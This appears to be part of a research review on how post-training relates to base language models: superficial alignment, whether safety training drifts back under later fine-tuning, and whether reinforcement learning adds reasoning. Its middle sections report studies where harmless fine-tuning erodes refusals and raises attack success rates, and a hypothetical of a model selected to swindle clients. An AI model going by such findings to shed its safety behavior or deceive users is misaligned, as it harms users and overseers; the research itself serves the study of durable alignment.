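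The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and post-trained models gave similar results. Where the choices differed, the tokens often reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The choices mostly matched on words that carried the facts of an answer. Differences became rarer as a response went on.

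In the test, the base model predicts each token from the chat model's text up to that point, so the results don't show that it would have written nearly the same response by itself. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each position, independent of the other positions, the base model would have an 8% chance of matching ten tokens in a row. After its first mismatch, it would be continuing a different text. A single differing token can also change the rest of the response. A model will probably refuse a request if its response opens with "Sorry" and probably won't if it opens with "Sure", which is one reason researchers worry that safety training is shallow.

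Lin and colleagues next tried to get the same behavior from base models by prompting. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three examples of how to answer a request. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant offers sympathy, objects on ethical grounds and suggests something better. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. ChatGPT scored the responses to 200 hostile requests for safety. The overall score is the average of all six qualities.

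| Base model | Overall: plain prompt | Overall: URIAL | Overall: post-trained version | Safety: plain prompt | Safety: URIAL | Safety: post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | not reported | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored higher overall than their post-trained versions. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing post-training altogether, and think coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need it. The base models also had some help from earlier post-training, because Lin and colleagues adapted their description of the assistant from Llama 2 Chat's prompt and wrote the sample responses in a style they had noticed in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

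A base model's weights alone determine little about how safely it responds. Llama 2 70B's safety score was 1.50 with one prompt and 4.96 with another.

### Instruction following without instructions

URIAL still shows the model examples of instructions being followed. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that even this is unnecessary. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses without the prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against the same base model fine-tuned on prompts and responses together, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without fine-tuning, the base model won 2.4%.

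Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that the base model can already match responses to requests, but gives all good responses too low a probability to produce them. They tested this by giving the model an instruction and comparing the probabilities it assigned to the real response and to a response to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B gave the real response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% afterwards.

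Training on a single narrow task often worked too, though less well. Models trained only on math problems won 23.7% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, those trained only on poems won 22.9%, and those trained only on short Python programs won 16.9%. Their responses to other requests mostly didn't look like math, poems or code. The math models answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose, though they tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in their training data did. Models trained on records of chess games, by contrast, answered almost everything with another game and won only 2.1% of comparisons.

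Hewitt and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions to some extent with three handwritten rules and no further training. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With all three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them lowered that to between 10% and 16%.

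Deleting the prompts gave nearly the same result, 43.7%, when Hewitt and colleagues repeated the training experiments with an OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately included instructions and responses in its pretraining data. This addresses the possible objection that Llama 2's pretraining data may have contained them, which Meta hasn't ruled out.

These experiments are better evidence of the base model's influence than LIMA is. Training on poems had little effect on how the model wrote a recipe, so its recipe style must have come mostly from pretraining. However, the bar for success was low, since a 24% win rate means the model lost about three times out of four to one trained on roughly 1,000 examples.

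### Performance that keeps rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis looks right only because its supporters tested it on chat. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They measured performance on standard benchmarks, where answers can usually be checked automatically.

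Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, *a* was 19.47 and *b* was 7.66. The fitted curve gives 36% accuracy with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000, and 62% with the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. The law can't hold indefinitely, because the curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, but accuracy showed no sign of leveling off at LIMA's scale. Gains were smaller on other tasks. Ten times as much data improved coding scores by only about 10%, and instruction-following scores by 12% or 21%, depending on the dataset.

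The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the errors on math problems. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on LIMA's method of evaluation. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%. A judge can evidently prefer a chatty explanation that reaches the wrong answer. On questions needing several steps, however, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model.

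Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether post-training can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023. After fine-tuning on direct questions about these events, the base model correctly answered 65% of those same questions, but only 37% of questions that required a further step, such as naming that singer's father. A copy fine-tuned first on multi-step reasoning data containing none of the news, then on the news questions, reached 81% and 55%.

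These results refute the strong claim that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance on any task. They are less clear about where the skill came from. Training on thousands of math problems might build a new ability or make the model use an existing one more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) centers on whether training raises the likelihood of behavior the model could already reach or extends what it can reach. The paper argues that the training method doesn't determine which happens, since SFT on good enough demonstrations can teach new behavior, and reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify old behavior.

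Raghavendra and colleagues' results also leave a large role for the base model. Within each task, the curves for different base models didn't cross, so the model that was better with a little data was still better with a lot.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

The dispute is partly about definitions. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", so critics can count better reasoning as a new capability while supporters count it as better access to an old one. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that earlier studies had shown that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but not how much of alignment is superficial. They proposed counting as superficial whatever a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone, a definition that excludes mathematical reasoning.

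Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to single out the output layer. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems would have to include some way of reading English, planning a solution and calculating. With a model's weights θ available, the program could be much shorter:

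$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score of }P\text{ on }T\text{ with access to }\theta\ \ge\ \delta\}$$

Here *T* is the task and δ is the target score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

This puts the three kinds of support on one scale. A program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to fine-tune the model on them, or the weights of an adapter, and its length can always be measured in bits. The base model can also compress the prompt or the examples, because text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

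Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs for GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys rules such as avoiding commas. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. With a minimal prompt, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of them taken up by the Python script that runs the model, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths and training examples at middle lengths, while the longest useful programs were adapters.

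Reaching a base model's best score could take far more information. Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach the best GSM8K score they found for it, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes to reach its best on IFEval. SmolLM3's GSM8K score leveled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, all the models they tested came close to their best scores with about 1.25 kilobytes. The drop in size may be partly because both developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training.

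The gigabyte figure is probably much too high. Storing all three billion of SmolLM3's weights takes about that much space, so the program most likely contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The fine-tuning data compresses to only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored this data and repeated the training should, in principle, reach the same score.

### What the measurement settles

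On this account, both sides were right. Supporters had shown that a short program achieves most of the improvement in score, and critics had shown that the last part can require a much longer one. For Olmo 3 32B, a program about 275 times as long (151 kilobytes instead of 545 bytes) added six percentage points. Programs longer than that added almost nothing more.

This agreement depends on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Under this version, post-training can teach more than format, since a short program might contain a reasoning strategy as easily as a style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

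Their figures are also only upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program, and a shorter one may exist. They couldn't estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so how much information a base model holds about a task remains unknown. Program length also doesn't include the work of finding the program, even if that took training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

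Nearly everyone wants models to score high on all three tasks. Solving a math problem differs in this respect from taking a side on immigration or deciding whether to deceive a user, where the same model could behave either way.

### What one bit can decide

Suppose a base model can write equally well as an honest financial adviser and as a swindler, and does each half the time. It already has nearly everything both characters need, including the vocabulary, knowledge of markets and a sense of what clients want to hear. Post-training needs to supply only a single bit to select one of them, so either adaptation would be extremely superficial when measured by task complexity. But that bit determines whether the model advises clients honestly or cheats them.

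Bhatia and colleagues' experiment on political stances comes close to this case. With DPO, they moved the same starting model strongly toward either supporting or opposing abortion, depending on which responses counted as better. One bit is enough to specify that choice, and the base model can't explain the difference in stance because it was the same in both cases.

Counting tokens can lead to the same mistake. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measured the effect of such rare changes in models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. Token probabilities were almost the same before and after training at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more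 than 98% with another. But inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions wiped them out. SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

The base model still affects how much information a choice requires. With an ideal code, specifying an option that the base model produces with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Something it does half the time takes one bit, something it does once in a hundred takes about 7, and something it does once in a million takes about 20. Even 20 bits is small compared with a 4,358-bit program. A behavior that the base model can't produce has to be described from scratch, which might take megabytes. So a base model can make some kinds of assistant much harder to create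 than others, but it doesn't determine which of the easy ones a developer ends up with.

This arithmetic assumes that one choice carries over to every situation. That is roughly true if a base model contains whole characters that post-training can select from, as in the persona selection model. If post-training instead has to set honesty about money, medicine and politics separately, each domain will need its own bits.

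Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that post-training can affect a model unevenly. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could usually tell the difference, but the models failed to do so in their answers and often got it backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average but changed the internal representation of the text itself relatively little. On a separate task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

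Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled newspaper texts to an otherwise identical set of fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, where it tended to mistake human messages for AI ones. A classifier trained on the base model's representation of news made the same mistake with the chats. The new examples had taught the model which way to answer about news, and the base model's representation determined how that training affected its answers about chats, which the new examples didn't include.

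## Whether aligned models drift back to pretrained behavior

If post-training mostly selects among behaviors a base model already has, the behaviors it didn't select may still be there. Researchers can test this by training the finished assistant on something unrelated. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer later fine-tunes it on school math problems. The math problems contain neither harmful requests nor refusals, so they can't teach the model to comply. If it starts complying with harmful requests anyway, the safety training had suppressed the old behavior without removing it.

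Some researchers go further and argue that pretraining pulls an aligned model back toward its old behavior. That claim needs separate evidence, because a model might lose whatever it learned last. The data used in later training also has to be unrelated to the old behavior, because examples of that behavior could teach it directly.

### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency of aligned models to return to their pretrained behavior "elasticity". They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, where better predictions save bits. A model has limited capacity, so the best overall compressor uses that capacity where it saves the most bits.

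For example, suppose a developer pretrains a model on 2 trillion tokens and aligns it on 20 million. If the model compresses the alignment data worse by one bit per token, the total compressed size grows by 20 million bits. The same change on the pretraining data adds 2 trillion bits, 100,000 times as much. So when new data competes for the model's capacity, compressing the alignment data less well increases the total size far less than doing the same to the pretraining data.

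Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

$$F\;\propto\;|\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here |𝒟<sub>i</sub>| is the size of a dataset and ΔD<sub>KL</sub> is how far the model moves away from it. *F* is the same for both datasets, so the model should move 100,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

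"Resistance" is the prediction that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior during alignment. "Rebound" is the prediction that a more thoroughly aligned model returns to that behavior faster when later training works against the alignment.

The theorem behind the formula assumes that the model fits the pretraining data, the alignment data and the new data at the same time. Real training happens in stages, and fine-tuning normally doesn't revisit the pretraining corpus, so its loss doesn't reward the model for continuing to compress that corpus well. Because the theorem doesn't model these stages, it also can't show whether the order of training matters. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is its assumption that all the datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

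The direction of the result is also in doubt. The paper measures fit by subtracting the ordinary compression rate from a constant, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text describes a higher value as worse. As printed, the theorem implies that new, unrelated data improves the model's fit to the alignment data, which contradicts the paper's argument. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

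### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (backward). Training backward produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest gap was only 0.0002. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint back to the first and 0.202 going forward.

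A simpler explanation may be that earlier checkpoints write more predictable responses, since loss depends on how predictable the target text is. The earliest checkpoint had already been through a third of the fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons measures a return to the pretrained model itself.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, became negative faster and ended up more negative. The change then leveled off. This rebound also appeared when the negative reviews came first, and training on safe and unsafe responses instead of reviews gave a similar pattern.

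A higher starting score can explain why a model's score fell faster, but not why it ended lower. Models trained on more positive reviews may have learned more about film reviews in general, which would help them learn from the negative ones. In any case, the second dataset was the opposite of the first, so training on it could have moved the models back without any tendency to return to pretrained behavior.

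Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed it. It also grew with the amount of pretraining in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama, taken between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result is the most relevant to the theory, which ties the pull toward pretrained behavior to the size of the pretraining corpus. But larger and longer-trained models may learn any new data faster, including negative reviews. A useful control would measure how quickly the same checkpoints learn something that doesn't reverse earlier training.

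Ji and colleagues present these results as curves and don't check whether rebound grows in proportion to corpus size, as their formula implies it should. They also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

### What makes the rebound stronger

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the mechanics of SFT. Let *S* be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. In the simplest version of their theory, each response is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect the others. A small SFT update then changes *S* in proportion to

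$$S(1-S)\Big[\sum_y p(y)\,\big(a(y)-b(y)\big)\;-\;S\sum_y a(y)^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_y b(y)^2\Big]$$

where *p*(*y*) is the share of response *y* in the training data, *a*(*y*) is its share of the model's aligned responses, and *b*(*y*) is its share of the model's other responses. The first sum is the effect of the new data. The other two make up what the paper calls the rebound force.

The sum of *a*(*y*)² measures how narrow the aligned behavior is. It equals 1 for a model with a single stock refusal and 0.1 for a model that uses ten refusals equally often. If *S* is 0.9 and the model's other responses are so varied that the last sum is close to zero, the rebound force is about −0.9 with one refusal and −0.09 with ten. If the new data is unrelated to safety, the first sum is also close to zero, and only the rebound force remains.

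The pretraining corpus doesn't appear in this formula. Training on new responses lowers the probability of whatever the model currently favors, so the theory predicts that training pushes the model away from its current behavior, whether or not that behavior came from alignment.

Huang and colleagues tested how the variety of refusals in training data affects how well safety lasts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals: a single repeated sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied refusals, and refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower sets lost it faster during later training, including when the later data was Alpaca, which has little to do with safety.

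The Alpaca result is better evidence than the film reviews that old behavior survives alignment. However, the researchers had also trained the base models on Alpaca before the safety training, to teach them to follow instructions. The second round of Alpaca training may have returned the models to that earlier stage instead of to their pretrained behavior.

Rebound also occurred in the other direction. Models trained to give harmful advice quickly went back to normal when the researchers trained them on good advice. Elasticity can explain this too, because the models rarely gave harmful advice before they were trained to.

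This explanation accounts less well for the fact that the return was incomplete. After the longest safety training, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on opposing data until its safety rate had fallen back to where it began. The model still gave each token of the earlier safe responses about 40% more probability, on average, than it had before the safety training. Models with more of the original safety training also relearned safe behavior faster. The opposing training had evidently suppressed the safe behavior without erasing all the effects of the safety training.

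*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result inside the network. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model's signal for refusal was still present, but a stronger signal for compliance outweighed it near the output. A few safety examples restored refusals.

Huang and colleagues' theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. They can't measure the two forces directly in a full-size model, so their experiments test only whether the model's behavior fits the predicted pattern.

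### Which training examples cause the drift

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual examples that cause the drift. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by gradient size, which reflects how strongly an example would change the weights. The table shows the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and its pretrained and aligned versions.

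| Examples | Qwen2.5 7B: from pretrained | Qwen2.5 7B: from aligned | Llama 3.1 8B: from pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B: from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with large gradients moved both models toward their pretrained versions and reduced safety the most. This is some of the most direct evidence for elasticity, but the format of the examples may explain the shift. Many had very short answers, whereas aligned models usually give long ones. Learning to answer briefly could make an assistant resemble its base model in style even if it had no tendency to revert.

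Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large gradients point from the aligned weights toward the pretrained ones. The large gradients pointed that way slightly more than moderate ones did, but only in parts of the final layer, and the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41). The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Guo and colleagues found that random examples and those ranked highest or lowest by gradient all did comparable damage, so the pattern may not be general.

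### The first few words

Safety training may be easy to undo partly because it changes so little of each response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that base and chat models differ less as a response goes on. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), later training can easily alter the opening tokens, so even a small amount of harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

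*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reduced this shallowness by changing the order of DPO's training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, the new order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. It contrasts this with a study that filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models stayed resistant through long later training on the missing material, presumably because they had little of that knowledge to recover.

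### Forgetting whatever came last

Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually align a model last, so forgetting could look like a return to pretrained behavior. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and tries to preserve safety with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested the effect of order by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then a capability task, or the reverse. The three capability tasks were sets of science and common-sense questions, and every task had 2,261 examples. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on its first task, averaged over the three capability tasks.

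| Safety task | Loss on safety when it came first | Loss on capability when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic statements | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Avoiding social bias | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Responding well to feedback about unsafe remarks | 2.8 | −0.2 |

The model forgot the safety task more in all nine pairings. Since the datasets were the same size, the amount of fine-tuning data can't explain the difference. Ung and colleagues point to the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the weights move away from their best values. If Δθ is the change in the weights during the second task and *H* is the matrix of curvatures after the first, then

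$$\text{increase in first-task loss}\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper curvature than the capability tasks, and curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting. This explanation doesn't require any pull back toward pretrained behavior. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also explains safety loss through curvature, and derives that the loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

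However, the order-swap results don't rule out elasticity. Pretraining probably taught the model a good deal of science and common sense, which could have protected its performance on the capability tasks. On one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored only about 61% before the second task, so its score couldn't fall far before reaching chance.

Bach and colleagues found other evidence for forgetting when they fine-tuned the already aligned Qwen3 4B on several subjects in turn. Training on medical questions cut its math score by 32.5 points, but by only 2.5 when they left out the examples with large gradients. The same filter lowered its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 16.6% to 6.0%, which suggests that the losses of math skill and safety share a cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, the filter protected safety without reducing the loss of other skills.

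Later training doesn't always undo the effects of earlier training. After standard preference training, Bhatia and colleagues' models mostly kept the political stances they had learned in SFT.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Alignment data is usually smaller than the pretraining corpus and seen later in training, so elasticity and forgetting predict much the same drift. Studies that put safety data into pretraining come closest to separating the two explanations. In *Safety Pretraining*, models that saw warning tags on harmful text during pretraining had an attack success rate of only about 8% after fine-tuning on math. Tags added only during fine-tuning gave less durable protection. But the models tagged during pretraining probably also saw many more tagged examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

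Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and continued to the end each time. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% gave the safest model after fine-tuning on math, even though starting immediately meant training on more safety data. The amount of safety data therefore didn't alone determine how well safety lasted. Recency can't explain the difference either, because the safety data was equally recent in all three.

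*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared two copies of a model with the same ordinary pretraining. One had standard safety training, and the other had also learned from a safety-pretrained teacher, which gave token-by-token guidance on the copy's own responses. Fine-tuning on math raised the attack success rate by 11.6 percentage points in the first copy and 5.0 points in the second. The pretraining corpus alone therefore doesn't determine how far a model drifts. This result could still be consistent with elasticity, because the teacher's guidance added to the alignment data.

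A cleaner experiment would vary the amount of opposing text and the order of training independently. Researchers could scatter a fixed set of examples of some behavior through the pretraining of several models and give other models the same examples at the end. Within each group, they would vary how much of the pretraining text shows the opposite behavior. They would then match the models on how often each shows the behavior and fine-tune them all on the same unrelated data. If Ji and colleagues are right, drift should depend on the amount of opposing text and not on the order. If forgetting causes the drift, the models that learned the behavior last should lose it fastest.

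A test that takes less compute could use an existing base model that names many colors when asked for its favorite. Researchers would train it to say green, then train it to say orange, and then fine-tune it on math. If the math training pulls the model back toward its pretrained behavior, the original mix of colors should return, but if the model is only losing what it learned last, it should start saying green again.

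## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning the base model lacks

The experiments on drift used math training only to disturb an aligned model, but developers mostly use it to improve reasoning. It may add a new ability or only make an existing one more reliable. Researchers can test which of these happens more easily for reasoning than for most behavior, because a program can check the answers. They can sample a base model thousands of times on one problem and count the correct solutions. To do the same for tact or fairness, they would first have to agree on what counts as success.

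The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a reward of 1 when its final answer is right or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Many recipes apply this method directly to a base model, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't complicate the comparison between the base model and the trained one.

### Counting attempts

Kang and colleagues' pass@64 is one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

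$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score averages this over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is twelve times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. Evidence of a new ability would instead be the trained model solving problems that the base model fails to solve in any practical number of attempts.

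### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six math benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding and visual reasoning, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

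The sets of solved problems also overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5 7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

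| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on held-out problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by five points, mostly late in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 on the held-out problems level with or very slightly above the base model's, and all six did so on an easier benchmark. The evidence that training failed to expand the range of problems the model can solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that training narrowed it.

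Some kinds of training can take a model beyond the base model's limits. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the base model at every *k*. Reinforcement learning is more restricted because the model learns only from its own samples.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, and with enough attempts it can do so by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The starting model reached a perfect pass@k at 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 answers would succeed 97% of the time within 100 attempts. Even on AIME, whose answers run from 0 to 999, random guessing would find the right one 64% of the time in 1,024 attempts.

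To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME questions that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is less of a concern in coding, because it almost never produces a program that passes every test.

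Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts. At a threshold of 20%, their starting model solved 15% of a set of unfamiliar math problems, and a version trained with GRPO solved 23%. At 80%, the figures were 1% and 12%. This measure is a better guide to a model's usefulness. But everyone already agrees that training makes models more reliable, and at a 20% threshold, a problem counts as unsolved if the model finds a sound solution only once in 50 attempts.

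A second approach is to check the reasoning itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another language model approved its reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no gain on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

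They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in half its attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%. The average reward is 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and unsound ones 0.35 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument applies only if the model already reasons soundly in some attempts, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

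The weak point in the evidence is the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. It also approved most solutions with a wrong final answer. One altered number in a long solution is easy to miss, and the judge may do better with the cruder mistakes of a base model, but its approval is still poor evidence that the reasoning was sound.

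### Longer runs and less familiar problems

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they studied hadn't trained for long enough. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, a prolonged training run in which researchers reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss of pass@k, and another project that improved pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) tested this with a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes the early phase as expanding the model's reach by unlocking abilities that were "dormant during pretraining". The same phase could also be described as amplification, because the test can't distinguish an ability the base model lacked from one it used too rarely to appear in 1,024 samples.

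Smaller experiments also mix the two effects. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught a model to format its answers, and 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient scoring. The paper also tested 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

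Whether training extends a model's reach also depends on the kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that it did on zebra puzzles, which are logic problems about who lives in which house. These puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than math and code. On AIME, the paper's 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the base model throughout the tested range of k. The paper also warns that pass@k depends on sampling settings, because more random sampling restores some of the variety that training removes. Yue and colleagues had matched the randomness of the base and trained models' outputs, but this closed only part of the gap.

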